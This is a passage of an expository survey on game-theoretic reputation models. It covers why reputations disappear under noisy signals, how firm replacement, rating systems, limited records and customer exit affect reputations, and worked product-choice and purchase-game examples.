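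Relative entropy explains why frequent action undermines punishment but not the reputation argument. Dividing a month into shorter periods spreads the month's information over more predictions without reducing the total. Customers can be distrustful in more periods, but each period is proportionally shorter, so their distrust can last for about the same number of months. Faingold and Sannikov cite a separate result by Faingold that the 1992 payoff bounds hold in continuous time and hold uniformly in discrete time, however short the periods are.

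In the provider's example, news about quality keeps arriving even if customers choose a service level of 0. The premise that signals keep arriving fails if customers can leave and nobody learns anything about a firm without buying from it. A customer who stays away expects no review and sees none, so her prediction is exactly right even if she is wrong about how hard the firm would have worked for her. Her distrust therefore uses up none of the allowance of 4.6, and later customers can stay away forever. Greater patience doesn't help the firm, because waiting brings no new evidence.

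## Why reputations under noisy signals do not last

A normal firm cannot keep a reputation for high effort for ever, even if customers never leave and reviews keep arriving. Cripps and colleagues proved that in every equilibrium its customers eventually become almost certain that it is normal. The payoff guarantee still holds because it applies to the firm's earnings as measured from the first period, even though the belief behind those earnings is temporary.

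Once customers are confident that a firm exerts high effort, a bad review hardly changes their minds, so the firm can shirk now and then with almost no harm to its reputation. No single review reveals the occasional shirking, but over thousands of reviews the evidence accumulates and customers learn what kind of firm it is.

### What the theorem assumes

The firm is either normal or a commitment type, as before. Every signal must be possible whatever the players do, so that no run of reviews can prove that a firm is normal. The signals must also identify the firm's action, so that customers could work out any fixed pattern of effort from a long enough record. Finally, customers must have only one best reply to the commitment action, and a normal firm that expects this reply must prefer a different action, so the commitment action cannot be part of an equilibrium of a single round. High effort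 in the product-choice game meets this condition, because customers who expect it buy the customised product, and a normal firm would then prefer to shirk.

Under these assumptions, if the firm is normal, customers' belief that it is the commitment type converges to zero with probability one. This holds in every Nash equilibrium, at every discount factor below 1, and for any initial reputation short of certainty. Reviews satisfy the assumptions whether they are right 99.9% of the time or two times in three, so very little noise is enough.

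Under the condition on the commitment action, a reputation can still last if a normal player has no wish to betray it. In the coordination game that Cripps and colleagues study, for example, a player known for playing "top" gains nothing by switching to "bottom".

The theorem requires customers to have a single best reply, which excludes a firm committed to working exactly half the time, because customers are then indifferent between the two products. If reviews are right 90% of the time and δ is above 0.625, a normal firm can also work half the time forever, as in the equilibrium without a lottery described earlier. Customers then learn nothing, and the firm's reputation never changes. The theorem does apply to a firm committed to working 51% of the time, because customers then have only one best reply.

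Cripps and colleagues also allow for many possible commitment types, including types that follow a changing plan instead of repeating one action. A normal firm still loses its reputation for following such a plan if it would always eventually gain by departing from the plan.

### Why a reputation cannot settle above zero

The proof supposes that a normal firm's reputation might survive and derives a contradiction.

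Under Bayes' rule, a customer cannot expect the next review to raise the firm's reputation on average, because if she did, she should have raised it already. From the customers' point of view, the reputation is therefore a number between 0 and 1 with no predictable drift. This makes it a bounded martingale, which converges to a limit with probability one. If the firm is normal, the limit cannot be 1, because customers who update correctly do not become certain of something false.

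Suppose a normal firm's reputation has some chance of settling at a level such as 30%. Reviews then no longer change customers' beliefs, even though customers still consider both types possible. This can happen only if they expect the same reviews from both types. Since different levels of effort produce different patterns of reviews, customers must expect a normal firm to work about as reliably as a committed one.

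Relative entropy gives a sense of how quickly this must happen. Mailath and Samuelson present Gossner's newer version of the proof, which uses the limit on customers' total error in predicting a normal firm's reviews. If a normal firm starts with a reputation of 50% and its reviews are right two times in three, there can be at most about 50 periods, on average, in which its reputation is at least 50% and customers expect a normal firm to shirk at least half the time. After that, either its reputation has fallen or customers expect a normal firm to behave better.

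Customers who expect high effort from both types buy the customised product. If their beliefs have almost stopped changing, they will keep buying it for a long time whatever the next reviews contain. The firm reads the same reviews, so it can work this out.

With δ at 0.99, shirking once raises the firm's average payoff by 0.01. If customers will buy the customised product for the next 570 periods regardless of today's review, the review can affect only what happens after that. Even if the firm's payoff in every later period fell from 3 to 0, its average would fall by less than 0.01, so a normal firm would certainly shirk.

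Customers know what the firm has seen and what it will conclude, so they must expect a normal firm to shirk. But their beliefs could settle above zero only if they expected a normal firm to work. The supposition is therefore false, and a normal firm's reputation must fall to zero.

In equilibrium, the firm sometimes cheats before its reputation has settled. This is easiest to see in a Markov equilibrium, where behaviour depends only on the firm's current reputation. If a normal firm were certain to work at some reputation, reviews would not change that reputation, and the firm would gain nothing from a good review. So, like the service provider in Faingold and Sannikov's example, it must shirk with some probability at every reputation, and every review therefore carries a little information about its type.

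The decline can be very slow. If reviews are right two times in three and a normal firm shirks one time in ten, its reputation takes about 1,900 reviews to fall from 50% to 1%. If the firm shirks one time in a hundred, the fall takes about 184,000. Benabou and Laroque found in 1992 that a player eventually reveals its type in every Markov equilibrium of a game of strategic communication. Cripps and colleagues later extended the conclusion to all Nash equilibria, including those in which customers respond to the record in more complicated ways.

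### Why a reputation can last when effort is visible

When customers can see effort, the product-choice game has equilibria in which a reputation lasts forever. In them, both types of firm always work, so customers learn nothing and the firm's reputation stays where it started. A normal firm does not shirk, because a single lapse would prove that it is normal, and customers would buy the standard product from then on.

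Noise removes this threat. Suppose reviews are right two times in three, the firm's reputation is 50%, and customers think a normal firm works 99% of the time. A bad review then lowers its reputation only to 49.75%. A normal firm will keep working only if bad reviews have real consequences. Under noise, a bad review can hurt the firm's reputation enough to matter only if customers expect the two types to behave differently, and in that case the reviews gradually reveal the firm's type.

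Some reputations do not last even when effort is visible. If the commitment type exerts effort only three times in four, a lapse does not rule out that type, because a committed firm also lapses. The observed action is then a noisy signal of the firm's type, and the theorem applies again.

In the early chain-store models and similar games that never end, a monopolist can keep its reputation for most or all of the game. These models assume that entrants see everything the monopolist does. Mailath and Samuelson are uncomfortable relying on such equilibria because these equilibria have no counterpart once there is any noise.

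### How the firm behaves afterwards

A firm without a reputation may still have reasons to work. Cripps and colleagues show that if later customers can see what earlier customers bought, play converges to an equilibrium of the game in which everyone knows that the firm is normal. The outcome for customers depends on how accurate reviews are. If reviews are right 90% of the time, play may converge to an equilibrium in which a patient firm often works and earns up to 1.875. If reviews are right two times in three, play must converge to the firm exerting low effort and customers buying the standard product, however well the firm behaved in its early years. At that accuracy, this is the only equilibrium outcome when everyone knows that the firm is normal.

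A further theorem concerns games in which some outcome of a single round is a strict equilibrium, meaning that each player would lose by changing its action alone. Low effort with the standard product is an example. For any initial reputation, any discount factor and any probability below 1, there is an equilibrium of the repeated game in which, with at least that probability, a normal firm and its customers play this outcome in every period from some period on.

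Even a firm that always shirks sometimes gets a run of good reviews, which could restore its reputation and customers' trust. Cripps and colleagues allow for this in their construction by dividing the later part of the game into blocks. When the firm's reputation is very low, the firm shirks and customers buy the standard product throughout a block, whatever the reviews. If good luck has lifted the reputation above a threshold by the end of the block, the players switch to a different equilibrium. Otherwise they begin another block. Because the firm is shirking, its reputation tends to fall, and from a low enough starting point it will probably never reach the threshold.

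This theorem assumes that a very small doubt about the firm's type leaves at least one equilibrium payoff almost unchanged. Cripps and colleagues suspect that the assumption is unnecessary but could not prove that.

Mailath and Samuelson apply the result to reviews that are right two times in three. If the firm is patient enough, it earns at least 1.75 in every equilibrium, compared with 1 if customers knew its type. Yet in one of these equilibria, the firm almost certainly ends up shirking in every period, and customers buy the standard product.

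### Long-lived opponents and hidden beliefs

The proof assumes that the firm knows what its customers believe. That is reasonable when everyone reads the same reviews, but in many business relationships, both parties are long-lived and have private information. For example, a company may interpret a market price in light of its own output, which its rivals cannot see. A firm in such a relationship may not know whether its partner trusts it, and so may not know when it could shirk with little consequence.

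Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2004), in *Disappearing Private Reputations in Long-Run Relationships*, showed that reputations still vanish in this case if the signals identify both players' actions. Suppose a long-lived customer's private experience has convinced her that the firm will work, and she plans to keep buying the customised product. The firm can't see her experience, but it sees noisy signals of what she buys. As long as her experience affects her purchases, those signals gradually reveal it. If it stops affecting them, the firm no longer needs to know about it. Either way, the firm eventually becomes confident that she will keep buying, and the contradiction follows as before.

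The original theorem left open the possibility that reputations last a million periods in one equilibrium and a billion in another, with no upper limit. In the same work, Cripps and colleagues rule this out. For a given game, initial reputation and degree of patience, there is a date after which, in every equilibrium, a normal firm has less than a 1% chance of ever again having a reputation of 1% or more. Such a date also exists for any smaller percentage. Otherwise, there would be a sequence of equilibria in which reputations lasted longer and longer. The limit of that sequence would be an equilibrium with a permanent reputation, which the original theorem excludes. The proof does not give a formula for the date.

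A similar argument applies to games with a fixed end. If the game is long enough, reputations disappear by some date that does not depend on its exact length. The result also holds when the two players see different signals of each other's conduct.

Cripps and colleagues show that when beliefs are private, the players' behaviour eventually approaches a correlated equilibrium of the game without types. In a correlated equilibrium, each player acts on private information that is statistically related to the other's, as if a mediator had given each of them a confidential recommendation. Here that information comes from the players' own histories.

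All these results require players to discount the future. If a player cared equally about every period, even a tiny change in beliefs could affect enough distant periods to deter a lapse.

### How both results can be true

The payoff guarantee is compatible with the disappearance of reputations because the two results take their limits in different orders. Fudenberg and Levine fix the firm's initial reputation, consider increasingly patient firms, and show that a patient enough firm is sure of nearly the Stackelberg payoff. Cripps and colleagues fix the firm's patience, let time pass, and show that customers eventually find out that the firm is normal. The smaller a firm's reputation, the more patient it must be for the guarantee to be useful, so at any fixed discount factor a normal firm's reputation eventually becomes too small.

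The earlier formula shows how this happens. Suppose δ is 0.999 and reviews are right two times in three. A firm with a reputation of 1% can count on an average payoff of 1.84. If its reputation falls to one in a million, it can count on 1.51 from then on, because the rest of the game is like a new game that starts with the lower reputation. At about one in two trillion, the guarantee falls to 1, which the firm can get by shirking, whatever its customers believe. A lucky run of reviews can still raise its reputation, and the guarantee with it, but Mailath and Samuelson note that the chance of this goes to zero as the record grows longer.

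One objection is that these events may be so far in the future that they hardly matter. If a firm with a discount factor of 0.999 earned 2 in each of its first 5,000 periods and 1 in every period after that, its discounted average payoff, measured from its founding, would be 1.993, compared with 2 if it never lost its reputation.

Mailath and Samuelson accept the arithmetic but give several reasons to care about the long run. An economist studying a market often does not know how old its relationships are, and the firms' early years may be long past. A social planner would care about all customers, including those in the distant future. Economists are also often interested in a market's steady state, which by definition excludes its early years. In their original paper, Cripps and colleagues add that customers may care whether they come early or late. With reviews that are right two times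 in three, a patient normal firm's early customers mostly get high effort, which gives them 3 if they buy the customised product. Customers who come late enough get low effort, buy the standard product and receive 1.

This reply is convincing for customers and outside observers, since neither group has reason to discount later periods as the firm does. But it does not show that reputations decline within any practical length of time. The examples above range from roughly 1,900 to 184,000 reviews, depending on how often the firm shirks, which in turn depends on the equilibrium. The theorem excludes permanent reputations in this model, but a reputation could still outlast the firm's founder or the market. Cripps and colleagues conclude that a model of lasting reputations needs some way to renew customers' uncertainty about the firm's type.

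### When customers learn the type from other sources

A reputation can also wear away even when customers see everything the firm does, if they receive outside news about its type that a normal firm cannot imitate, such as press reports about its owners' motives.

Wiseman (2009), in *Reputation and exogenous private learning*, showed for the chain-store game that part of the payoff guarantee survives if the news is noisy enough, even if the monopolist cannot see it. Hu (2014), in *Reputation in the presence of noisy exogenous learning*, extended this result to more general games, using the relative-entropy formula mentioned earlier.

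Mailath and Samuelson apply Hu's formula to the product-choice game with visible effort. Suppose that each period brings one piece of news, which points to the wrong type with probability α, and that a normal firm works in every period. The news lowers the logarithm of the odds that the firm is committed by an average of

ℓ = (1 − 2α) log[(1 − α)/α]

per period. High effort pushes the other way when customers don't expect it. As in the earlier counting argument, the firm's reputation at least doubles after each distrustful purchase, which raises the logarithm of the odds by at least log 2. If such surprises happened in more than a fraction ℓ/log 2 of all periods, the firm's reputation would rise until customers expected high effort, and the surprises would stop. In the long run, customers can therefore buy the standard product in at most that fraction of periods.

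| Chance that the news is wrong | Largest share of distrustful periods | Payoff guaranteed to a very patient firm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 79% | 0.42 |
| 0.30 | 49% | 1.02 |
| 0.40 | 12% | 1.77 |
| 0.45 | 3% | 1.94 |

If the error rate is below about 0.22, the share reaches 100% and the formula gives no guarantee. At slightly higher rates the guarantee is still useless, because the firm can earn 1 by shirking. It becomes useful at an error rate of about 0.30.

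These figures are lower bounds, so a low figure does not mean that the firm will earn little. *Entry Deterrence with Public Signals* works out the equilibrium itself, in a chain-store game with a fixed number of markets. The monopolist earns *v* when an entrant stays out and 0 when it shares the market, and loses *x* when it fights. An entrant gains *k* if the monopolist shares and loses *c* if the monopolist fights. A tough monopolist always fights, and a normal one chooses whether to fight or share. After each market, everyone sees a noisy signal of the monopolist's type.

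In every equilibrium, each entrant enters if the monopolist's reputation is below a cutoff and stays out if it is above. The cutoffs rise as the last market approaches, because the monopolist has less future business to protect. If a normal monopolist ever shares a market, it loses its reputation and every later entrant comes in.

Without outside news, adding more markets eventually deters the early entrants however small the monopolist's initial reputation, provided that fighting costs less than the discounted value of keeping all later entrants out. With news, this happens only if the cost of fighting is at or below a lower threshold. The reason is that a fight now buys only temporary protection. An entrant at the cutoff is indifferent, which requires the chance of a fight to be *k*/(*c* + *k*). By Bayes' rule, a fight then multiplies the monopolist's reputation by (*c* + *k*)/*k*. If the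 monopolist is normal, the news gradually pulls its reputation back down to the cutoff, at which point it must fight again. For a monopolist with a very small reputation, the expected time this takes is

(log[(c + k)/k] + m)/D,

where *D* is the relative entropy between the two types' news, and *m* is the average distance by which the logarithm of the odds falls below the cutoff when it first crosses it.

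In the paper's numerical example, *v*, *k* and *c* are all 1 and a fight costs 5. The news is a number drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.5, centred on 1 for a tough monopolist and on 0 for a normal one. A fight doubles a small reputation, but the news then erodes it so fast that the monopolist gains, on average, fewer than five markets without entry. Each is worth 1, so the total gain is less than the fight costs. If the monopolist's initial reputation is low enough, the first entrant comes in, however many markets lie ahead. Without news, a monopolist with a discount factor of 0.95 could deter early entrants in a long enough game if a fight cost less than 19.

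More patience cannot solve this problem. A patient monopolist puts more weight on future profits, but each fight protects it for only a limited number of markets. As δ approaches 1, the highest cost at which full deterrence is possible approaches a finite limit, even though the value of keeping entrants out forever grows without bound. In the theorem of Cripps and colleagues, a patient firm's payoff barely changes, but here, if the monopolist is normal and fighting costs more than the threshold, the expected share of markets with entry approaches 100% as the number of markets grows.

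Noisier news restores the classical result. In the example, if the standard deviation were above about 2.1, a patient enough monopolist would deter all early entrants in a long game and earn an average payoff approaching the full monopoly payoff. Hu's formula guarantees only part of that payoff under the same conditions. But more informative news does not always weaken deterrence. If the monopolist is impatient, a more informative signal that splits some bad news into very bad and mildly good news can delay the next entry.

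When the news prevents full deterrence, entrants gain and the normal monopolist loses. If a market is worth more to an unchallenged monopolist than to an entrant who shares it (*v* greater than *k*), the monopolist loses more than the entrants gain. Consumers may still benefit from the extra competition, which the model does not describe in detail.

These results depend on the game having a last market. *Entry Deterrence with Public Signals* notes that the same game, if it continues without end, also has an equilibrium in which no one ever enters, however informative the news is.

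## What can keep a reputation alive

Cripps and colleagues' result that reputations disappear depends on the firm's type being fixed and the record being unlimited. For a reputation to last, either the type must be able to change or something must limit what customers learn. Economists have modelled both possibilities in markets where trade never stops.

### Firms that may have changed

In *Who Wants a Good Reputation?*, Mailath and Samuelson (2001) study a market with competent and inept firms. Inept firms can exert only low effort, but competent firms can choose high or low effort, and they work hard to show that they aren't inept. A firm's reputation in this model is the probability that it is competent.

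Mailath and Samuelson later gave a simplified version. A good result is worth 1 to a customer and a bad one 0. As before, the result is good with probability *p* after high effort and *q* after low effort. High effort costs the firm *k*. Customers pay their estimate of the chance of a good result, so if they expect competent firms to exert high effort, a firm with reputation μ charges μ*p* + (1 − μ)*q*. At the end of each period, a new firm, which may be competent or inept, replaces the old one with fixed probability *r*, and customers don't notice the change.

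Let μ_G be the firm's reputation next period after a good review, and μ_B its reputation after a bad one. A competent firm will work if

δ(1 − r)(p − q) × (p − q)(μ_G − μ_B) ≥ k.

Effort raises the chance of a good review by *p* − *q*. A good review instead of a bad one raises next period's price by (*p* − *q*)(μ_G − μ_B). The firm discounts this gain and receives it only if it is still in business, which gives the factor δ(1 − *r*). The condition is stricter than necessary because it leaves out how today's review affects prices after the next period.

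The incentive to work depends on the gap between μ_G and μ_B, the firm's reputation after a good and a bad review. Suppose firms are never replaced and reviews are right two times in three. At a reputation of 50%, a good review raises it to 67% and a bad one lowers it to 33%. At 99%, the two reviews lead to 99.5% and 98.0%. At 99.9%, neither review changes it much, so a firm that has convinced its customers has little to gain from effort.

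Without replacement, a competent firm never works, even at first, provided that its behaviour depends only on its current reputation and it does not randomise. The proof is simplest when reviews are equally accurate about high and low effort, so that one good and one bad review cancel out. Suppose that a competent firm shirks at some reputation. Both types then behave identically, so reviews no longer change customers' beliefs, and the firm receives the lowest possible price for ever. A firm one good review below that point would also shirk, because effort could only help it get there. Repeating this argument shows that the firm shirks at every lower reputation too. When its reputation is close enough to 100%, nothing it does for a very long time will noticeably affect its price, so it shirks there, and therefore at every reputation.

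Replacement removes the contradiction. Suppose that a new firm takes over in one period out of 20 on average, and half of new firms are inept. Even an endless run of good reviews then can't raise the firm's reputation above about 95%, because customers allow for the chance that the firm was recently replaced. From there, one bad review lowers it to about 89%. At every reputation the firm can reach in the long run, a good review leaves it at least 6.5 percentage points higher than a bad review would. If δ is 0.99, working all the time is an equilibrium when effort costs up to about 0.0067. That is small compared with the 1/3 that effort is worth to the customer, but the true limit is higher because a good review also raises later prices. Mailath and Samuelson prove that at any replacement rate strictly between 0 and 1, some positive cost of effort is low enough to make working all the time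 an equilibrium.

The firm thus benefits from its customers' fear that it has gone bad. But too much turnover also removes the incentive to work. *Lecture 10* (Wolitzky, 2024) notes that if a new firm arrived every period, past reviews would be irrelevant and no firm would work. It also notes that constant low effort is always an equilibrium, because if customers expect no effort even from competent firms, a good review does not raise the price. The model therefore shows only that lasting effort is possible.

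In the model, customers also respond only to the firm's current reputation. Mailath and Samuelson defend this assumption for markets where many customers have separate private experiences and cannot coordinate a punishment. If all customers saw the same reviews, they could pay a low price for several periods after each bad one. That would motivate a firm to exert effort if effort costs it little, even if everyone knew that it was competent.

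In the 2001 paper, new firms compete to take over a departing firm's reputation. Competent firms are most likely to buy an average reputation and try to improve it. Inept firms do better by buying either a low reputation or a high one that they then run down.

### Career concerns

In Bengt Holmström's 1982 model of career concerns, effort also fades as employers learn about a manager's talent, but the manager does work at first. Output is the sum of talent, effort and luck, and nobody, including the manager, knows how talented the manager is. Employers see past output and pay what they expect the manager to produce. They know how much effort to expect and allow for it when judging talent, so working that hard does not mislead them, but a manager who worked less would look less talented.

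Suppose one period's output is as informative about talent as everything employers knew at the start. After *n* periods, employers give each past output a weight of 1/(*n* + 1) when they estimate the manager's talent. An extra unit of effort raises the next wage by 1/2 in the first period but by only 1/101 in the hundredth. With a discount factor δ of 0.9, the extra unit adds about 1.56 to discounted future wages in the first period, 0.53 in the tenth and 0.08 in the hundredth.

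Wolitzky explains why the manager works at first and the competent firm does not. A talented manager produces more than an untalented one even when neither makes an effort, so a reputation for talent remains valuable. A competent firm that shirks is no better than an inept one. Its reputation therefore becomes worthless once customers expect it to stop making an effort, so it has no reason to work earlier to build one.

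If the manager's talent changes randomly over time, employers never finish learning about it. The manager's effort then settles at a positive level, which is higher when talent changes more relative to the luck in output.

### A guarantee after every record

*Impermanent types and permanent reputations* (Ekmekci, Gossner and Wilson, 2012) adds unobserved replacement of the firm to the standard model with a commitment type. Each new firm is committed with the same probability μ as the first. The paper's payoff guarantees hold in every Nash equilibrium, and one of them holds after every possible record.

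In the earlier proof, customers' total error about a firm that always works could not exceed −log μ. Replacement adds about *r* to this allowance in each period, because a committed firm may not last. But it also means that, whatever the record, there is a chance of at least *r*μ that a committed firm has just taken over. The firm's reputation therefore can't fall below *r*μ. In the product-choice game, a normal firm can count on at least

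2 − (2/c)[−(1 − δ) log(rμ) − log(1 − r)]

from any point onwards, where *c* is again the smallest error that a distrustful customer can make.

Suppose μ is 1%, δ is 0.999, reviews are right two times in three, and a new firm takes over once in a thousand periods on average. Then the guarantee is about 1.56, and it holds after every record. Without replacement, the guarantee was 1.84, but it held only at the start.

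Replacement must be rare, but not too rare given how patient the firm is. If it happened once in a trillion periods, the guarantee after a very bad record would be only 0.86, less than the firm can earn by shirking. Ekmekci and colleagues show that the guarantee approaches the Stackelberg payoff if the firm becomes patient quickly enough as replacement becomes rare. This happens, for example, when the game is played very frequently.

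A firm can earn a high payoff without behaving well in every period. Mailath and Samuelson describe an equilibrium, based on work by Phelan (2006), in which customers see effort and firms are sometimes replaced. After a lapse, a normal firm's reputation is close to zero, but each period of high effort roughly doubles it. If one firm in a hundred is replaced each period and half of new firms are committed, six periods of high effort in a row raise its reputation from 0.5% to about 60%. A normal firm is then certain to shirk, and has to rebuild its reputation from the start.

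### Ratings and short records

Buyers can also remain unsure about a seller's fixed type if they see only part of its record. *Sustainable reputations with rating systems* (Ekmekci, 2011) studies a product-choice game in which a central body, such as an online marketplace, sees every noisy signal and publishes one of a finite number of ratings. Buyers see only the current rating. If they know that the seller is normal, hiding information can't raise the seller's best available payoff. But if the seller may be a suitable commitment type, there is a rating system and an equilibrium in which the seller gets almost its Stackelberg payoff after every history.

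A high rating leads buyers to choose the customised product, while a low one means the seller is being punished. The seller works except during punishments, which are rare. A buyer who sees a high rating cannot tell whether the seller is committed or a normal seller who is not currently being punished.

Ekmekci shows that a well-designed rating system can keep buyers unsure in this way, but other systems may not. The same paper describes rating systems that make almost all buyers better off and the seller worse off, so the best design depends on whether it is meant to benefit buyers or the seller.

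A second approach limits how far back customers can see. Mailath and Samuelson illustrate it with a simple case of a model by Liu (2011), in which each customer sees only the firm's effort in the previous period. After high effort, customers buy the customised product and a normal firm shirks. After low effort, a normal firm works half the time, and customers buy the customised product with probability (2δ − 1)/(2δ), or about 49% if δ is 0.99. The firm earns an average of exactly 2, though in the long run it works in only one period out of three. This example requires customers to start out believing that the firm is at least 50% likely to be committed, but Liu's general model does not.

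In *Limited records and reputation bubbles*, Liu and Skrzypacz (2014) allow longer records. Customers see the firm's exact actions in the last *K* periods, but not what other customers bought or how long the market has existed. The firm gains more from shirking when customers trust it. Once its visible record is clean, a normal firm exploits its customers. It then needs *K* consecutive periods of good conduct to rebuild its reputation.

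Customers who can still see the lapse know that the firm is opportunistic, but they trust it more as the clean part of the record grows. They expect it to keep building its reputation until it can exploit later customers who can no longer see the lapse. Liu and Skrzypacz call this a reputation bubble. In a stationary equilibrium, the firm's action depends only on what the current customer can see. If *K* is large enough, a patient firm earns nearly the Stackelberg payoff after every history in every such equilibrium.

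### When customers copy one another

Short records can also leave a hard-working firm with a low payoff. In *Reputation Building under Observational Learning* (Pei, 2022), each customer sees the firm's effort in the last *K* periods and at least the previous customer's choice. If the initial probability that the firm is committed is low enough, there is an equilibrium in which a patient normal firm earns no more than it could by always shirking. In the product-choice game, that payoff is 1 for any finite *K*.

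Suppose that customers see one period of effort and one previous purchase, and initially give the commitment type a probability of at most one in nine. The first customer buys the standard product, and later customers nearly always copy the one before. If the last customer bought the standard product and the firm worked, the next one switches to the customised product with probability only (1 − δ)/δ. A firm that always works therefore waits about 99 periods on average for a customer to switch if δ is 0.99, and about 999 if δ is 0.999. After that, customers keep buying the customised product as long as the firm works. The longer wait cancels the benefit of greater patience, so the firm's discounted average payoff is 1 in both cases.

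The customers are behaving rationally. When they distrust the firm, a normal firm exerts high effort just often enough to make the overall chance of high effort one half, which leaves them indifferent between the products. A customer who sees recent high effort may be facing a normal firm that is rebuilding its reputation and will soon exploit it again. Reputation cannot keep doubling until distrust ends, as it does under a full record, because later customers cannot see the earlier effort.

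Earlier purchases contain some information about effort that customers can no longer see. But as δ approaches 1, customers copy each other almost every time and each purchase becomes less informative, so the fixed allowance of error permits an ever longer period of distrust.

A reputation can survive even when customers have short memories. Pei shows that a patient seller can secure nearly the Stackelberg payoff in every equilibrium if customers see only its last action, and not one another's choices or the date. This result requires the seller to gain more from shirking when customers distrust it, so it does not cover the product-choice game, where the firm always gains 1 from shirking. Private information about the seller's current effort can also stop customers from copying one another. But when customers see all earlier choices, this information guarantees the Stackelberg payoff only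 if some signals are almost conclusive evidence of high effort.

Pei's possible example is Tanzanian farmers who continue to suspect local sellers of adulterating fertiliser. The farmers can see what their neighbours buy, but there is little evidence on how much they know about each seller's past conduct, so the example is consistent with the theory but does not test it. The model also assumes that later customers can see how hard the firm worked even when the previous customer did not trust it. This is plausible if that customer bought a standard product, but not if she bought nothing.

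## How exit breaks the argument

A firm can win over distrustful customers only if someone buys from it. In the product-choice game, even distrustful customers buy the standard product. But in many markets, a distrustful customer buys nothing, a disappointed partner leaves, or a struggling firm closes. Exit is endogenous if the probability of such an ending depends on the players' actions or on the record.

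### Four kinds of exit

The mildest kind of exit occurs when customers stay away. The firm remains open, and any later customer could still buy from it. In *When is Reputation Bad?*, Ely, Fudenberg and Levine (2008) call a repeated game in which short-lived players have this choice a "participation game". Crucially, staying out hides the long-lived player's action from everyone who comes later.

A patient opponent may instead end the relationship for good. *Reputation and screening in a noisy environment with irreversible actions* (Ekmekci and Maestri, 2019) studies a principal, such as an employer, who sees only noisy signals of an agent's conduct and decides each period whether to continue or stop irreversibly. Both players are long-lived, so the principal can consider what she might learn by waiting, which a customer who buys only once has no reason to do.

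Sometimes the players' actions end the game without anyone choosing to leave. In Luo (2024), *Reputation in the Shadow of Exit*, the probability that the game survives depends on what both sides do. For example, a rival that successfully enters a market may drive out the incumbent, and a successful attack on a currency may bring down the central bank that defends it.

Finally, the seller may close. Bar-Isaac's *Reputation and Survival* (2003) models a monopolist whose customers slowly learn how good her product is. If she learns this at the same rate as they do, a long enough run of bad luck can lead her to close.

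All four differ from a fixed chance that the game will end. A firm that survives each period with probability λ, whatever anyone does, weights next period's payoff by δλ instead of δ. It behaves like a less patient firm, and the earlier payoff guarantee still applies with this lower discount factor. Suppose δ is 0.9999 and the firm has a one-in-a-thousand chance of closing each period. Its effective discount factor is then just under 0.999. With a reputation of 1% and reviews that are right two times in three, its guarantee in the product-choice game falls from 1.98 to 1.82. The loss disappears as the chance of closure shrinks.

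Suppose that the firm can close only in periods when customers distrust it, and that each such period carries a 5% risk of closure. A firm that customers trusted would never close, so its effective patience would seem very high. But a new firm must first get through the period of distrust. It has about a 74% chance of surviving six distrustful periods, the most it can face if customers see its effort. It has less than a 2% chance of surviving 81, the average limit when they see only noisy reviews. Raising δ changes neither figure. Luo makes the general point that the game may be expected to end sooner than the standard proof allows for customers to start trusting the firm, so reputation can be useless even to a very patient player whose actions everyone sees.

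### When nobody buys, nobody learns

Exit can break the reputation argument even without noise. Mailath and Samuelson show this with the purchase game. The customer first decides whether to buy, and the firm chooses its effort only if she does. The firm's payoff is again listed first.

| | Buy | Don't buy |
|---|---|---|
| High effort | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Low effort | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

After a sale, everyone can see how hard the firm worked. If the game is played once, the firm would shirk after a sale, so the customer doesn't buy and both get 0. If the firm could commit to high effort, the customer would buy and both would get 1.

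Suppose the game is repeated with a new customer each time, and customers initially see a 10% chance that the firm is committed to high effort. If they expect a normal firm to shirk, a purchase is worth 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 to the first customer, so she stays away. The second customer learns nothing from this, because a committed firm and a normal one look the same when neither makes a sale. She still puts the chance of commitment at 10% and stays away too, as does everyone after her. In the product-choice game with visible effort, a hard-working firm with the same initial reputation would face at most three distrustful customers, whereas here it can face infinitely many.

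If the firm is committed, its customers are wrong to put a 90% chance on shirking, but they never find out because they don't buy from it. The committed firm therefore earns 0, as the normal one does. Mailath and Samuelson credit this equilibrium to the fourth example in Fudenberg and Levine's 1989 paper.

The equilibrium requires customers to believe that a normal firm would shirk if somebody did buy. This belief is plausible even for a patient firm, which need not impress later customers if they would forgive a lapse. Suppose that after one lapse customers conclude that the firm is normal and start buying, but would stop forever after a second lapse. A firm with a discount factor of at least one half then works in every period after the first lapse. Shirking at the first sale earns it 2 immediately and 1 per period from then on, while working first would only postpone the extra profit.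 So a normal firm shirks at the first sale, as the first customer fears.

In this version of the equilibrium, a single sale would start trade permanently, whether the firm worked or shirked. But the first buyer expects to lose 0.8, and because she buys only once, the benefit goes to later buyers. The model has no prices, so the firm can't offer her a discount for taking the risk.

Fudenberg and Levine's theorem still holds when customers can leave, but the payoff it guarantees the firm is 0 at every discount factor. High effort is no longer identifiable, because it looks the same as low effort when nobody buys. Staying away is a reasonable reply to low effort, so the theorem cannot rule out customers staying away from a firm that always exerts high effort.

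The purchase game also has better equilibria. If customers expect a normal firm to work and would stop buying after a lapse, a patient firm can earn 1 in every period. Missing evidence therefore makes good conduct an unreliable way to gain trust, but trade is still possible.

Patience can matter again in other models of entry. Levine (2021) studies a trap in which a player with a bad reputation behaves dishonestly and so keeps that reputation. The trap cannot exist if the player is patient enough, but it is the only equilibrium over an intermediate range of patience. Patience can help only if good conduct by a distrusted player has some chance of changing what others believe, and in the purchase game's bad equilibrium it has no chance of doing so.

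A few undeterred customers would provide that chance. Ifrach, Maglaras and colleagues (2017), in *Bayesian Social Learning from Consumer Reviews*, study buyers who differ in how much they will pay for a new product. In their model, buyers learn the product's quality if the price is low enough that some keen buyers purchase it however bad the reviews are.

The same remedy works in the purchase game. Suppose one customer in 20 always buys. The others refuse to buy only if they think the chance of high effort is at most 50%. If the firm works while they are refusing, each sale to a customer who always buys at least doubles its reputation. Starting from 1%, it needs at most six of these sales to win over the others, and six take about 120 periods on average. By working every time, the firm guarantees itself an average payoff of about 0.33 if δ is 0.99 and 0.89 if δ is 0.999. The guarantee approaches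 1 as δ does, so a small but steady flow of evidence restores the original argument for a sufficiently patient firm.

### A sample that stops at a bad moment

Customers who start out willing to buy can still leave a good firm after an unlucky run of bad reviews, before later reviews offset them.

Suppose the firm always works and its reviews are right two times in three. Customers buy at first, but they leave for good as soon as bad reviews outnumber good ones by *k*. If *k* is 1, the firm loses its customers after a bad first review. It can also lose them later, for example after one good review followed by two bad ones.

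Let *a* be the probability that the firm's surplus of good reviews over bad ones ever falls one below its current level. With probability 1/3, the next review is bad and this happens at once. With probability 2/3, the next review is good, and the surplus must then fall by one twice. Each fall has probability *a*, so

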